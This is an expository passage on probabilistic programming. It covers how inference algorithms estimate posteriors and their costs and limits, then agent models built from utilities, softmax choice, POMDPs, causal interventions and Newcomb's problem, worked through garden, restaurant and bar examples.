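The arguments make a reasonable case that an agent's credences should fit together and that it should plan to update by conditioning, but they don't ensure that those credences are accurate. If the agent in the garden had begun with credence 0.001 in rain instead of 0.2, its credence after seeing wet grass would be about 0.01 instead of 0.71. No bookmaker can guarantee a profit from either version of the agent, and no other set of credences is certain to be more accurate than either version's. The choice of prior depends on evidence and judgement, or on further principles that remain contested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* notes that coherence also requires certainty of every logical truth, which no agent with limited time can achieve.

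A probabilistic program that halts with probability one defines coherent credences, but the agent running it may still have incoherent ones. If the agent estimates the probabilities of rain and no rain, given wet grass, from separate batches of runs, it might get 0.71 and 0.30. A bookmaker who sold it both bets at those prices would make a profit of 0.01.

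## How does a program update its beliefs, and what does that cost?

Separate batches of runs can give an agent incoherent credences because each batch only estimates the posterior. Inference means computing or estimating the posterior that a program and its evidence define, and inference algorithms differ in their speed and errors. In the garden example, we can check each algorithm against the known credence in rain given wet grass, about 0.714.

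### Listing the traces

Exact enumeration automates the table of garden traces. It follows every path through the program by taking both branches at each `flip`, multiplies the probabilities along each path, and then conditions on the evidence as before.

The answer is exact, but every extra coin toss doubles the number of traces. Thirty tosses give about a billion, and `dry_days()`, which counts the dry days before the next rain, has infinitely many.

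But many traces repeat the same work. Stuhlmüller (2015), in *Modeling cognition with probabilistic programs*, describes an algorithm that compiles a discrete program into a system of equations, so that each repeated subproblem is solved only once. Suppose we want the probability e that `dry_days()` returns an even number. Either it rains at once, with probability 0.2, or a dry day comes first and an odd number must follow. So e = 0.2 + 0.8(1 − e), which gives e = 0.556 without listing the infinitely many traces. The saving depends on how often subproblems recur, and the algorithm saves nothing on a program that reaches a new situation on every path.

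### Guessing and checking

Rejection sampling runs the query loop directly. Since about 28 in 100 garden runs are accepted, each accepted run takes 3.6 attempts on average. The accepted runs follow the posterior exactly, but an agent that estimates a probability by counting them still has a sampling error. With N accepted runs, the typical error is √(0.714 × 0.286 / N). The agent needs about 7,840 accepted runs, or 28,000 attempts, to come within 0.01 of the right answer 95 per cent of the time. Coming within 0.001 equally often takes a hundred times as many.

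The loop becomes impractically slow as evidence accumulates. Suppose the agent models twenty gardens in twenty towns with independent weather, and learns that all twenty lawns are wet. A complete run matches this evidence with probability 0.28²⁰, or about one run in 100 billion. At a million runs a second, the first success would take more than a day on average. The loop is slow because it discards all twenty gardens whenever one lawn comes out dry. An agent that treated the gardens one at a time would need an average of only about 71 attempts in total to get an accepted run for each.

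Likelihood weighting keeps every run and weights it by the probability of the evidence given that run. Suppose the agent can't see the lawn but has a sensor that reads "wet" on 90 per cent of wet lawns and 10 per cent of dry ones, and it now reads "wet". In 100 typical runs:

| Run | Number | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, with or without the sprinkler | 20 | 0.9 | 18 |
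| Sprinkler only | 8 | 0.9 | 7.2 |
| Neither | 72 | 0.1 | 7.2 |

The credence in rain is 18/32.4, or 0.556. The average weight, 0.324, estimates the probability of the reading, which helps an agent compare this program with a rival. Weights also work for a temperature reading of 14.3 degrees, which no simulated temperature would match exactly.

If the agent sees directly that the grass is wet, every weight is 1 or 0 and the method reduces to rejection sampling. Van de Meent and colleagues point out that good guesses become exponentially rarer as the number of random choices grows. With twenty gardens and twenty sensors all reading "wet", a few runs carry nearly all the weight. Measured by effective sample size, a common metric, it takes about nine million weighted runs to match one run drawn from the posterior.

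Importance sampling, of which likelihood weighting is a special case, draws runs from a chosen distribution, called the proposal, and adjusts their weights to correct for any difference from the prior. If the prior probability of rain is 0.2 but the agent draws rain with probability 0.7, it must multiply the weight of each rainy run by 0.2/0.7 and of each dry run by 0.8/0.3. A proposal close to the posterior wastes few runs, but finding one may be as hard as the original problem.

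### Changing one choice at a time

Markov chain Monte Carlo starts from one trace that fits the evidence and keeps altering it, so it does not have to find a good trace from scratch each time. *Lightweight Implementations of Probabilistic Programming Languages Via Transformational Compilation* (Wingate, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2011) shows how to add this kind of inference to an ordinary programming language. The method names each random choice by its position in the trace and stores its value in a database, so that a later run can reuse it. The paper demonstrates the method on Bher, a compiled version of Church, and on Stochastic Matlab.

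The usual form is single-site Metropolis-Hastings. The algorithm picks one random choice in the current trace, draws a new value for it from the prior, and reruns the program. The other choices keep their old values, and the program draws fresh values for any that did not exist before. The algorithm then accepts the new trace with probability min(1, α), where

α = (n / n′) × (L′ × R′) / (L × R).

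Here n is the number of random choices in the old trace, L is the probability of the evidence given that trace, and R is the probability of the choices that the two traces share, excluding the redrawn one. The primed letters are the same quantities for the new trace. The factor n/n′ is needed for programs like `dry_days()`, whose traces vary in length, because any particular choice is less likely to be picked from a longer trace. If the algorithm rejects the new trace, it counts the old one again.

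In the garden example, n and R never change, so α is L′/L. With the sensor, a move from a wet lawn to a dry one has α = 0.1/0.9, so the algorithm accepts it one time in nine. It always accepts the reverse move.

If the agent has seen the wet grass directly, L′ is zero for a dry lawn, which leaves three traces: rain alone, the sprinkler alone, and both. The chain moves from rain alone to both with probability ½ × 0.1 = 0.05, because it must pick the sprinkler and then draw "on". It moves back with probability ½ × 0.9 = 0.45. It moves from both to the sprinkler alone with probability 0.4, and back with probability 0.1. In the long run, moves between two traces are equally frequent in each direction, so rain alone is nine times as common as both, and the sprinkler alone is four times as common as both. The chain therefore spends 10/14 of its steps on traces with rain, which is 0.714 again.

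These steps give less information than the same number of independent runs, because each trace resembles the last. The chain takes 45 steps on average to get from rain alone to the sprinkler alone, because it has to pass through the unlikely trace with both.

Suppose the agent learns that exactly one of the two causes was active. The traces that fit this evidence have prior probabilities 0.18 (rain alone) and 0.08 (sprinkler alone), so the credence in rain should be 0.18/0.26, or 0.69. A single-site chain that starts with rain alone can propose turning the rain off or turning the sprinkler on. Both changes violate the evidence, so the chain always rejects them. Its estimate of the probability of rain stays at 1, or at 0 if it started with the sprinkler alone. Running the chain longer doesn't help, and its output looks steady. Running several chains from different starting points would reveal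 the problem, because their estimates would differ.

Proposing to swap the two values fixes this, though someone had to notice that the problem needed a swap. A swap is its own reverse, so α is the ratio of the traces' prior probabilities. The chain accepts the move from rain to sprinkler with probability 0.08/0.18, always accepts the move back, and spends 69 per cent of its steps on rain.

### Running a population of traces

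Sequential Monte Carlo is well suited to the twenty gardens. It runs many copies of the program, called particles, and pauses them at each piece of evidence. It weights each particle by how well it fits that evidence, then draws a new set of particles in proportion to the weights, which duplicates the particles that fit well and drops those that fit poorly.

With 1,000 particles, about 280 have a wet lawn in the first garden. The algorithm draws 1,000 copies from those 280, runs each through the second garden, and repeats the process for each remaining garden. Twenty gardens take 20,000 garden simulations, whereas rejection sampling of complete runs needs about two trillion to get a single run in which all twenty lawns are wet.

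Copying makes the particles less varied. After twenty rounds, the 1,000 particles typically descend from fewer than thirty of the original runs, so the agent's estimate for the first garden rests on fewer than thirty independent guesses. Zaiser, Czenszak and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Computation for Efficient Programmable Inference in Probabilistic Programs*, describe a version that restores some variety by taking Metropolis-Hastings steps on every particle after each data point. The method also needs evidence that arrives in stages. If the program checks all its evidence at the end, no earlier evidence can guide the copying, and the result is ordinary likelihood weighting.

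### Slopes, fitted approximations and learned guesses

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is a Markov chain method for continuous unknowns. Suppose the agent doesn't know the daily chance of rain r, starts with every value equally likely, and has seen two rainy days in ten. The posterior density is proportional to r²(1 − r)⁸, and the slope of its logarithm is 2/r − 8/(1 − r). At r = 0.5 the slope is −12, so the density rises as r falls. The algorithm treats r as the position of a moving ball, gives it a random push, uses the slope to steer it for several small steps, and then accepts or rejects the end point to correct for the finite size of the steps. A single proposal can move far and still reach a plausible value, which matters most when a model has thousands of parameters. But as van de Meent and colleagues explain, the method needs the same set of unknowns in every run, and it needs a gradient,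 which doesn't exist for a yes-or-no unknown such as whether it rained.

Variational inference turns the problem into one of fitting. The modeller chooses a family of simple distributions q, and the algorithm adjusts q to bring it close to the posterior p, usually by minimising the divergence

D(q, p) = Σ q(x) log(q(x) / p(x)), summed over traces x.

A poorly chosen family can cause errors that more computing won't correct. Suppose q treats rain and the sprinkler as independent. The posterior gives the dry trace probability zero, so any q that gives it a positive probability has an infinite divergence. An independent q can avoid this only by making one cause certain. The best fit makes rain certain and gives the sprinkler probability 0.1, with a divergence of 0.34. Making the sprinkler certain gives a divergence of 1.03 at best. An agent using the best fit would believe in rain with credence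 1 instead of 0.71. A family that let the two causes depend on each other would contain the exact posterior.

Most probabilistic programming languages offer only a few ready-made objectives and ways of estimating gradients for this fitting. *Probabilistic Programming with Programmable Variational Inference* (Becker, Lew and colleagues, 2024) extends Gen, a system in which users can write their own inference algorithms, so that they can also build their own objectives and gradient estimators. The resulting code runs almost as fast as hand-written code.

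Learned, or amortised, inference does most of its computation in advance. The agent runs its program forward many times, producing pairs of hidden causes and observations, and trains a function to predict the causes from the observations. Each new query then takes one quick evaluation. Stuhlmüller describes a variant that learns such inverse models from samples from other inference algorithms. Training in advance is worthwhile for an agent that meets the same kind of question repeatedly, but the function may be badly wrong on observations unlike its training data. Using it as a proposal for importance sampling keeps the speed and corrects some of the error. *GenSBI* (2026), a software library for learning posteriors from scientific simulators, can be part of a similar procedure, in which a scientist trains a neural network and then refines its answer with Markov chain methods.

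| Method | Programs it can handle | Effect of more computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | Discrete choices, few enough to list | Exact answer when it finishes |
| Compilation to equations | Discrete programs with recurring subproblems | Exact answer, or an iterative solution that improves |
| Rejection sampling | Any that halts, if the evidence has positive probability | Four times the runs halve the error |
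| Likelihood weighting | Any that halts, if the evidence has a computable likelihood | The same, from a much worse start when good guesses are rare |
| Single-site Metropolis-Hastings | The same, including programs whose choices vary between runs | Error shrinks if single changes can connect all the traces that fit |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | Programs that meet their evidence in stages | Error shrinks as particles increase |
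| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | A fixed list of continuous unknowns with a smooth density | Error shrinks, slowly if the posterior has separate peaks |
| Variational inference | Those with a posterior that some manageable family can fit | A better fit within the family |
| Learned inference | Those cheap enough to run forward many times | Better predictions on evidence like the training data |

### Programmable inference and recent gains in speed

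No single inference method in the table suits every program. Gen (2019) and similar systems therefore offer programmable inference, in which the modeller writes the model as one program and assembles the inference algorithm in another. The modeller chooses the proposals, such as swapping rain and sprinkler, and the system keeps track of the traces and probabilities.

The newest of these systems get much of their speed from graphics processors. Becker, Huot and colleagues (2026) present GenJAX in *Probabilistic Programming with Vectorized Programmable Inference*. It turns inference code for one trace into code that processes many at once. In a test that estimated a coin's bias from 50 tosses using 2,000 weighted samples, GenJAX took 0.106 milliseconds, hand-written code took 0.105, and NumPyro, another probabilistic language that runs on the same numerical library, took 0.151. Adding more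 samples takes almost no extra time until the processor runs short of capacity.

Their robot experiment shows how much time a good proposal can save. A robot in a building with a known floor plan must work out its position from noisy distance measurements. Two versions of sequential Monte Carlo with 200 particles took 51.4 and 135.3 milliseconds. A third version used only five particles but, for each one, tested a grid of positions against the measurements before proposing a position. It took 2.4 milliseconds and tracked the robot more accurately.

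Becker and colleagues also inferred the previous state of a board with 1,048,576 cells in Conway's Game of Life, where a cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. They used Gibbs sampling, which redraws one unknown from its exact distribution given the current values of the others, and updated large groups of cells together. After 500 rounds, in about 2.8 seconds, the program had found a board whose successor matched the target in about 93 per cent of cells. This is a good match, but the score doesn't measure whether the sampler visits boards in proportion to their posterior probabilities. The speed also comes with a restriction on the language. GenJAX requires the size of a trace to be fixed before the program runs, which excludes the open-ended recursion that makes Church universal.

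Zaiser and colleagues attack a different source of waste. Reassigning one data point to another cluster changes only a small part of a trace's probability, yet a simple implementation recalculates the whole thing. Their system first translates the probabilistic program into an ordinary one that computes the probability of a trace, and then into a version that stores intermediate results and updates only what has changed. They timed 16 kinds of Markov chain step in six models, including these three:

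| Step | New system | Full recalculation | Gen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reclassify one of 1,000 points as an outlier | 0.017 ms | 3.06 ms | 0.010 ms |
| Move one of 200 points, with no limit on the number of clusters | 0.183 ms | 6.64 ms | 5.14 ms |
| Change the parameters of a regression on 1,000 points | 5.93 ms | 3.05 ms | 1.77 ms |

The new system performs worse in the last row because every data point depends on the parameters, so there is nothing to reuse. It outperforms Gen mostly on models where the number of objects is unknown.

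They also found that Gen sometimes crashed or silently computed wrong probabilities when an experimental feature, off by default, was turned on. Wrong probabilities are hard to notice because a chain that uses them still converges and produces believable output. Zaiser and colleagues prove that both of their translation steps are correct. Their proof guarantees that each trace has the right probability, but a chain that uses those probabilities can still get stuck. The proof does not yet cover programs with general recursion.

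### Problems with no fast algorithm

Better engineering alone cannot make inference fast for every program. Suppose a program tosses n fair coins and uses the results as the true-or-false values in a logical formula. The probability that the formula is true is above zero exactly when some assignment of values satisfies it, so computing this probability also solves the satisfiability problem, for which no known method is fast in all cases. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is at least as hard as satisfiability, and Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that the same is true of approximate inference with a guaranteed error bound.

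Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010) give an example from cryptography in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability*. A one-way function is easy to compute but, cryptographers believe, infeasible to reverse. A program can draw a random password and quickly scramble it with such a function. Conditioning that program on a particular scrambled form means recovering the password, so if inference were always fast, this kind of password protection would not work.

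These are worst-case results. Inference can still be fast in the garden, and in most models that people write with a particular algorithm in mind.

### Problems with no algorithm at all

If a program has finitely many possible traces, inference by enumeration eventually finishes, though it may be slow. An exact reading on a continuous scale, however, has probability zero, so the usual ratio of probabilities becomes 0/0 and mathematicians have to define conditioning another way. Ackerman and colleagues prove that in this setting a program can generate two quantities to any precision even when no algorithm can compute the distribution of one given the other.

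The construction draws a whole number n with probability 0.8 × 0.2ⁿ, then generates the binary digits of a number x between 0 and 1. For each digit, it also runs one step of the nth program in a list of all ordinary programs. While that program is running, each digit is a fair coin toss. When it halts, the next digit is 0 with probability 2/3, and all later digits are fair coin tosses again. Generating the digits never requires knowing whether the nth program will halt.

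An agent that observes x and wants to infer which n produced it has to compare how likely x is under each n. Relative to fair tosses, the likelihood is exactly 1 if the nth program never halts, and 4/3 or 2/3 if it does, depending on the biased digit. Ackerman and colleagues show that anyone who could compute the posterior to any precision could recover these values one program at a time and so solve the halting problem, which is impossible. A second construction smooths out the jumps so that the posterior varies continuously with the evidence, but it is still uncomputable.

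An agent could round x to more and more digits and condition on each rounded value in turn. Its answers would approach the true posterior, but it would have no general way to tell how close they were.

Several conditions make the posterior computable again. If the evidence takes discrete values with positive probability, such as whether the grass is wet, the rejection loop works. If an algorithm can compute the density of the evidence given each hypothesis, Bayes' rule usually works. The agent can also compute the posterior if it observes a quantity plus independent noise with a bounded, computable density, even when the posterior given the exact quantity would be uncomputable. In the construction above, noise blurs the later digits of x, so a program that halts late has almost the same likelihood as one that never halts.

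An agent with a thermometer will probably never meet this obstacle, because real instruments have errors. But the obstacle does rule out an idealised agent that theorists might be tempted to assume, one that can condition any computable model on any observation given enough time.

### The posterior an agent has in practice

An agent that uses a probabilistic program therefore holds an approximate posterior, except in small or convenient cases. Predicting its credences requires knowing which algorithm it used and when it stopped, as well as its program and evidence. The choice of algorithm can make a large difference. In the wet-grass example, a long Metropolis-Hastings run gives about 0.71, while the independent variational fit gives 1. Inference takes even more computation when one query contains another, as when the agent models someone else's reasoning.

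The agent can't measure its error directly, because that would take the exact posterior, but it can test its algorithm on simulated cases. It runs the program forward, infers the causes from the simulated evidence alone, and checks whether events it gives a credence of 0.7 happen about 70 per cent of the time. The agent with the variational fit would find that it was certain of rain on every wet lawn but right about only 71 per cent of them. The test assumes that the program is a good model of the world, so it can detect errors in inference but not mistaken assumptions in the program itself.

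An agent can also remove some incoherence with little computation. If it takes its credences in rain and in no rain from the same batch of runs, they add up to 1 however small the batch. To stay coherent across every question it might face, it would have to store the runs and answer every question from them, including questions about events too rare to appear in any of the stored runs.

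## How is an agent that makes choices written as a probabilistic program?

To choose an action, an agent needs more than a posterior, such as being 71 per cent sure it rained. It also needs to predict the results of its actions and know how much it values each result. *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2017), an online book whose examples are working WebPPL programs, adds these parts. It starts with one choice between two restaurants and works up to long sequences of choices in places the agent can only partly observe.

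### A world model, a utility function and a rule for choosing

Tom can eat at an Italian or a French restaurant. His world model gives a distribution over meals for each restaurant, and his utility function assigns a number to each kind of meal.

| | Bad meal | Good meal | Spectacular meal | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | −10 | 6 | 8 | |
| Chance at the Italian restaurant | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
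| Chance at the French restaurant | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 5.3 |

The rest of the agent takes two lines:

```
EU(action) = average of utility(meal(action)) over the runs of meal
choose()   = the action with the highest EU
```

The random program `meal` takes a restaurant and returns a meal. The average is the expected utility from Savage's theorem, and computing it is an inference problem like those in the previous section. This agent always picks the French restaurant.

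People are less consistent than that, so Evans and colleagues mostly use softmax choice, in which the agent chooses each action with probability

P(a) = exp(α × EU(a)) / Σ exp(α × EU(b)), summed over all available actions b.

The number α sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. At α = 0 Tom chooses at random. He picks the French restaurant 55 per cent of the time at α = 0.1, 89 per cent at α = 1 and 99.8 per cent at α = 3. In WebPPL, the program draws an action uniformly at random and then calls `factor(alpha * EU(action))`, which multiplies the weight of that run by exp(α × EU).

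A softmax agent makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, as people plausibly do. The rule also gives every action some probability, so an observer inferring an agent's preferences from its choices can learn from its mistakes too. But the rule behaves oddly when options are duplicated. If an identical Italian restaurant opens next door to the first, Tom's chance of eating Italian at α = 1 rises from 11 to 20 per cent, although the food on offer is the same. Evans and colleagues also point out that many human errors are systematic, unlike softmax errors, which are random. Their example is Fred, who smokes every day even though he knows the risks and keeps trying to quit.

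### Planning as inference, and where it goes wrong

Planning as inference means finding an action by conditioning a model on the goal being reached or the reward being high. Suppose Tom wants only pizza, and only the Italian restaurant serves it. A program can draw a restaurant at random, condition on the meal being pizza, and return the restaurant. Tom is at the Italian restaurant in every run that satisfies the condition, so the program returns the right action.

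This works because each action has only one possible result. Suppose instead that option A gives a utility of 4 or 0 with equal chance, and option B always gives 3. The expected utilities are 2 and 3, so B is better. A program can model this choice by drawing an option at random and weighting the run. The probability of choosing each option then depends on how the run is weighted.

| Weight given to a run | Chance of A | Chance of B |
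|---|---|---|
| exp(utility of the outcome) | 58% | 42% |
| exp(expected utility of the option) | 27% | 73% |
| Utility of the outcome | 40% | 60% |
| Product of the utilities of ten independent outcomes | 2% | 98% |

Weighting each run by exp(utility) favours A, the worse option. The average weight of a run with A is (e⁴ + e⁰)/2, or 27.8, while every run with B has weight e³, or 20.1. The weighting changes the probabilities of the agent's luck as well as its action. In the weighted runs where the agent picks A, it gets the 4 about 98 per cent of the time, although the real chance is one half. So the agent chooses as if picking A would make it lucky. Steeper weights make this worse, and with exp(10 × utility) the program picks A more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Tom would make the same mistake, choosing the Italian restaurant 62 per cent of the time because it more often serves a spectacular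 meal.

Softmax choice avoids the problem by averaging each option's utility over its random outcomes before taking the exponential. A then has weight e², or 7.4, and B has weight e³, or 20.1. This requires a nested query, in which an inner query computes each option's expected utility before the outer query weights the action.

Weighting directly by utility needs no inner query. The average weights are the expected utilities, 2 and 3, so the program picks B three times in five. It favours the better option, but how strongly depends on where the utility scale starts. Adding 10 to every outcome makes the weights 12 and 13, and the chance of B falls to 52 per cent. Negative utilities, such as Tom's −10 for a bad meal, can't be used as weights.

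Multiplying the utilities of ten independent outcomes makes the choice favor the option with the higher average utility more strongly. The average of a product of independent numbers is the product of their averages, so the weights become 2¹⁰ = 1,024 and 3¹⁰ = 59,049. These weights are hard to estimate from samples because a run with A has weight zero unless all ten outcomes are lucky. That happens on average once in 1,024 runs, and such a run has a weight of over a million.

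### Preferences stated as probabilities

*Bob and Alice Go to a Bar* (Tolpin and Dobkin, 2021) identifies a related mistake in published models, including one in Evans and colleagues' book. These models condition on a future event as though the agent had already observed it. For example, Alice wants to meet Bob but can't contact him, and each of them habitually goes to the first of two bars 55 per cent of the time. The model draws a bar for each person and conditions on the two being the same, so Alice goes to the first bar with probability 0.55²/(0.55² + 0.45²), or 0.60. If she cares only about meeting Bob, however, she should go there every time, which would give her a 55 per cent chance of finding him, compared with 51 per cent if she follows the model.

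Tolpin and Dobkin also object to treating softmax as a model of imperfect choice. Suppose Bob eats scrambled eggs on 60 per cent of mornings and porridge on the rest. If eggs have the higher utility, every bowl of porridge counts as an error, but Bob would probably be less happy if he ate eggs every day.

They propose to state preferences as probabilities from the start. Let m be the probability that Alice would go to Bob's bar if she knew where he was going and liked both bars equally. Her program then conditions on her whole distribution for Bob's location instead of on one location. This is stochastic conditioning, and it multiplies the prior probability of each choice x by

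exp(Σ q(y) log P(y | x)), summed over Bob's possible locations y,

where q(y) is Alice's credence that Bob will be at y, and P(y | x) is m if x and y are the same bar and 1 − m otherwise. With m = 0.99, Alice goes to the first bar 66 per cent of the time. As m approaches 1, she goes there every time, as she should.

The formula takes a geometric mean over the possibilities, whereas ordinary weighting takes an arithmetic mean. For option A, the geometric mean of the weights e⁴ and e⁰ is e², so the program picks B 73 per cent of the time, as softmax does. Alice also behaves like a softmax agent who assigns a reward of log(m/(1 − m)) to meeting Bob. In these examples, then, the proposal predicts the same choices as softmax, but it treats the probabilities as basic and derives the rewards from them. This interpretation fits Bob's choice of breakfast better than it fits someone who wants as much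 money as possible but still picks A 27 per cent of the time.

### Choices that depend on later choices

The value of an action often depends on what the agent will do next. The standard model is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, the actions available in each, a transition function that gives a distribution over the next state, and a utility for each action in each state. The next state depends only on the current state and action. The expected utility of action a in state s is

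EU(s, a) = U(s, a) + average of EU(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the agent will choose there. In code, the function that chooses an action calls the function that computes expected utility, which calls the choosing function again to simulate the agent's next move. The agent is predicting its own behaviour, but this causes no paradox because the simulated agent always has one step fewer left, so the recursion ends.

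Suppose an agent on a line can move left, move right or stay still at each of ten steps. It has 59,049 possible sequences of moves, but only 100 combinations of position and time at which it has to choose. Memoisation, which Church also uses to keep Bob's eye colour stable, lets the agent solve the problem at each combination only once, even when several paths lead there.

The result is a policy, which specifies an action for every situation the agent could end up in, including ones it tries to avoid. Evans and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, who is hiking to a mountain peak. In dry weather she takes the short route, which runs along the top of a steep hill. If the ground is slippery enough that one step in ten goes sideways, she sets out on the long route, but her policy still covers the short one in case she slips onto it. Unlike slippery ground, a little softmax noise in her own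 choices hardly affects her plan, because a softmax agent rarely makes a mistake as bad as walking off a hill.

A small change to this program produces an agent with a systematic bias. A hyperbolic discounter divides the value of a reward t days away by 1 + kt. With k = 2, it values $100 in 30 days at 1.64 and $110 in 31 days at 1.75, so it prefers to wait for the larger sum. On day 30, it values the $100 at 100 and the $110 at only 36.7, so its preference reverses. Exponential discounting never causes this reversal, because the ratio between the two values stays the same as the dates approach.

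The bias has different effects depending on how the agent simulates its later choices. In one example, two agents with the same utilities and discount function want to eat at a vegetarian restaurant, and the shortest route passes a doughnut shop. The naive agent assumes its future self will share its present preferences, so it takes the short route and ends up eating doughnuts. The sophisticated agent correctly predicts the temptation and takes a longer route.

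### Acting on a belief

Tom and Alice always know what state they are in. Most agents don't, and the usual model for them is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* describes it as a combination of a Markov decision process and a hidden Markov model, a model in which an unseen state changes over time and gives off noisy observations. The agent keeps a belief state, a distribution over the possible states of the world, and updates it after every action and observation:

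b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s), summed over all earlier states s.

Here b is the old belief state and b′ the new one. T is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and O is the probability of observation o in s′. The sum predicts the effect of the action, and O then reweights the prediction by how well it fits the observation. As a program, the update is a query:

```
update(belief, action, observation) = query {
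  before = draw(belief)
  after  = transition(before, action)
  condition(observe(after) == observation)
  return after
}
```

Suppose a gardener wants a wet lawn but can't see it. Their only information comes from the sensor in the previous section, which is right nine times in ten. Their hose wets a dry lawn only eight times in ten, and a wet lawn stays wet.

| Event | Credence that the lawn is wet |
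|---|---|
| Start | 0.28 |
| The gardener waters the lawn | 0.86 |
| The sensor reads "dry" | 0.40 |
| The gardener waters it again | 0.88 |
| The sensor reads "wet" | 0.985 |

After the first watering, for instance, the credence is 0.28 + 0.72 × 0.8 = 0.856. Updating on a "dry" reading multiplies this by 0.1 and the remaining 0.144 by 0.9. Normalizing then gives 0.0856/0.2152, or about 0.40.

The gardener chooses based on the belief state. Suppose a wet lawn is worth 10, each watering subtracts 2, and the gardener looks only one step ahead. If the gardener's credence that the lawn is wet is b, watering raises it by 0.8(1 − b), which is worth 8(1 − b). This exceeds 2 whenever b is below 0.75, so the gardener waters at 0.28 and again at 0.40, and stops at 0.985.

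Looking further ahead gives the agent a reason to seek information. In one of Evans and colleagues' examples, an agent can repeatedly choose between two options. One always gives chocolate, and the other gives either champagne every time or nothing every time. The agent's credence in champagne is 0.3, and champagne is worth 20. Suppose chocolate is worth 8. An agent with a single choice takes the chocolate, since the other option is worth only 0.3 × 20 = 6 on average. With two choices, taking chocolate twice gives 16. Trying the unknown option first gives 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 8 = 17.6 on average, because the agent can continue with champagne if it finds it and switch to chocolate if it doesn't. The agent explores without a separate rule for curiosity because the recursion simulates what it will believe after each observation.

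This simulation takes a lot of computation. The time needed to solve a POMDP exactly can grow exponentially with its size, so an agent usually has to limit its planning. One shortcut in the book is for the agent to assume that it will stop learning after a few steps. Suppose the agent knows of a restaurant of quality 3 and two distant restaurants, side by side, one of quality 5 and one of quality 0, but can't tell from where it stands which is which. An agent that plans to learn would walk over and look, but one that assumes it will have stopped learning by then expects only 2.5 from either and may settle for the 3. The shortcut works much better on problems like the chocolate and champagne, where one step reveals what the agent wants to know.

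### Seeing wet grass and wetting it

Conditioning the garden program on wet grass raises the agent's credence in rain from 0.2 to 0.71. If the agent hoses the lawn itself, its credence in rain should stay at 0.2, because hosing wets the grass whether or not it rains. An agent needs this second kind of calculation to choose actions.

An intervention sets a variable by outside action, which changes its effects but gives no evidence about its causes. Pearl's notation for it is do(). Applied to a program, do() takes the text and returns an edited copy in which the chosen variable has a fixed value. For the garden, do(wet = true) gives:

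```
rain      = flip(0.2)
sprinkler = flip(0.1)
wet       = true
return rain
```

This program returns rain with probability 0.2. In the reversed garden program from the first section, which generates the grass before the weather, the same edit gives rain a probability of 0.71. An agent that planned with the reversed program would therefore expect hosing the grass to change last night's weather.

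Icard's *From Programs to Causal Models* defines an intervention on an arbitrary program as a computable function that takes the program's code and returns new code. The new code sets the chosen variables at the start and then blocks every later instruction that would change them. Blocking matters because a program, unlike a Bayesian network, may write to the same variable several times.

If a causal model is treated as a process that runs step by step, setting a variable to the value it would have taken anyway can change the outcome. Suppose Alf's neighbours Bea and Cam each want to help him when he is in trouble, unless the other is already doing so. Icard's program first checks whether Cam is helping and, if not, makes Bea intend to help. It then checks whether Bea is helping and, if not, makes Cam intend to help. They act on their intentions only after both checks. Setting "Alf is in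 trouble" to true makes both neighbours help, but if "Bea is helping" is also set to true, Cam stays at home.

Structural equation models, Pearl's standard framework, rule out this combination. If setting A would make both B and C true, then setting A and B together must also make C true. Icard takes the example as a reason to prefer programs. A defender of structural equations could reply that the story depends on timing, and that separate variables for "Bea is helping now" and "Bea is helping later" would remove the conflict. Icard accepts that explicit times would work, but values the program for matching the ordinary sentences, which don't mention times.

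Programs are so general that no algorithm can always determine whether one variable in a program directly affects another, as Icard proves. A search through possible interventions will eventually find an effect if there is one, but it may never end if there is none.

Conditioning and intervening sometimes give the same result. If the agent has no other evidence, its credence in rain is 0.2 whether it sees the sprinkler running or turns the sprinkler on, because the sprinkler's own coin toss is the only thing in the program that causes it to run. Icard notes that this holds generally for variables upstream of the one in question.

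An agent can also combine the two operations to work out what would have happened under different conditions. Suppose it has seen wet grass and wonders whether the grass would have been wet with the sprinkler off. It conditions on the wet grass, keeps the resulting beliefs about the weather, sets the sprinkler to off, and reruns the rest of the program. The probability of wet grass is then 0.71, the same as the probability that it rained. Without the observation, it would have been 0.2. Since do() returns a program, a model can also call edited copies of other models or of itself, so a few lines of code can define a very large model.

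### Newcomb's problem

The difference between conditioning on an action and performing it can change which action looks best. In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent faces a clear box containing $1,000 and a closed box. It may take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. One way to write the problem is:

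```
disposition = draw(one, both)
prediction  = if flip(0.99) then disposition else other(disposition)
action      = disposition
closed      = if prediction == one then 1000000 else 0
clear       = if action == both then 1000 else 0
return closed + clear
```

The disposition is whatever fact about the agent the predictor relies on. It causes both the prediction and the action, and the action has no effect on the prediction.

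| | Take one box | Take both | Better by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on the action | $990,000 | $11,000 | $979,000 for one box |
| Intervene on the action | $500,000 | $501,000 | $1,000 for both |

Conditioning on `action == one` makes the closed box 99 per cent likely to be full. Conditioning on `action == both` makes it 1 per cent likely to be full, so the agent gets an average of $10,000 from it, plus the $1,000 from the open box. Intervening replaces only the third line, so the chance that the closed box is full stays at one half whichever action the agent takes. Other starting probabilities for the disposition would change both figures in the bottom row, but under intervention taking both boxes would always be better by $1,000.

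Evidential decision theory ranks actions by expected utility conditional on the agent performing them, so it recommends taking one box. Causal decision theory ranks them by expected utility under intervention and recommends taking both. Defenders of two-boxing argue that the money is already in place, so leaving $1,000 behind can't help, while defenders of one-boxing reply that agents who decide to take one box usually leave with a million dollars.

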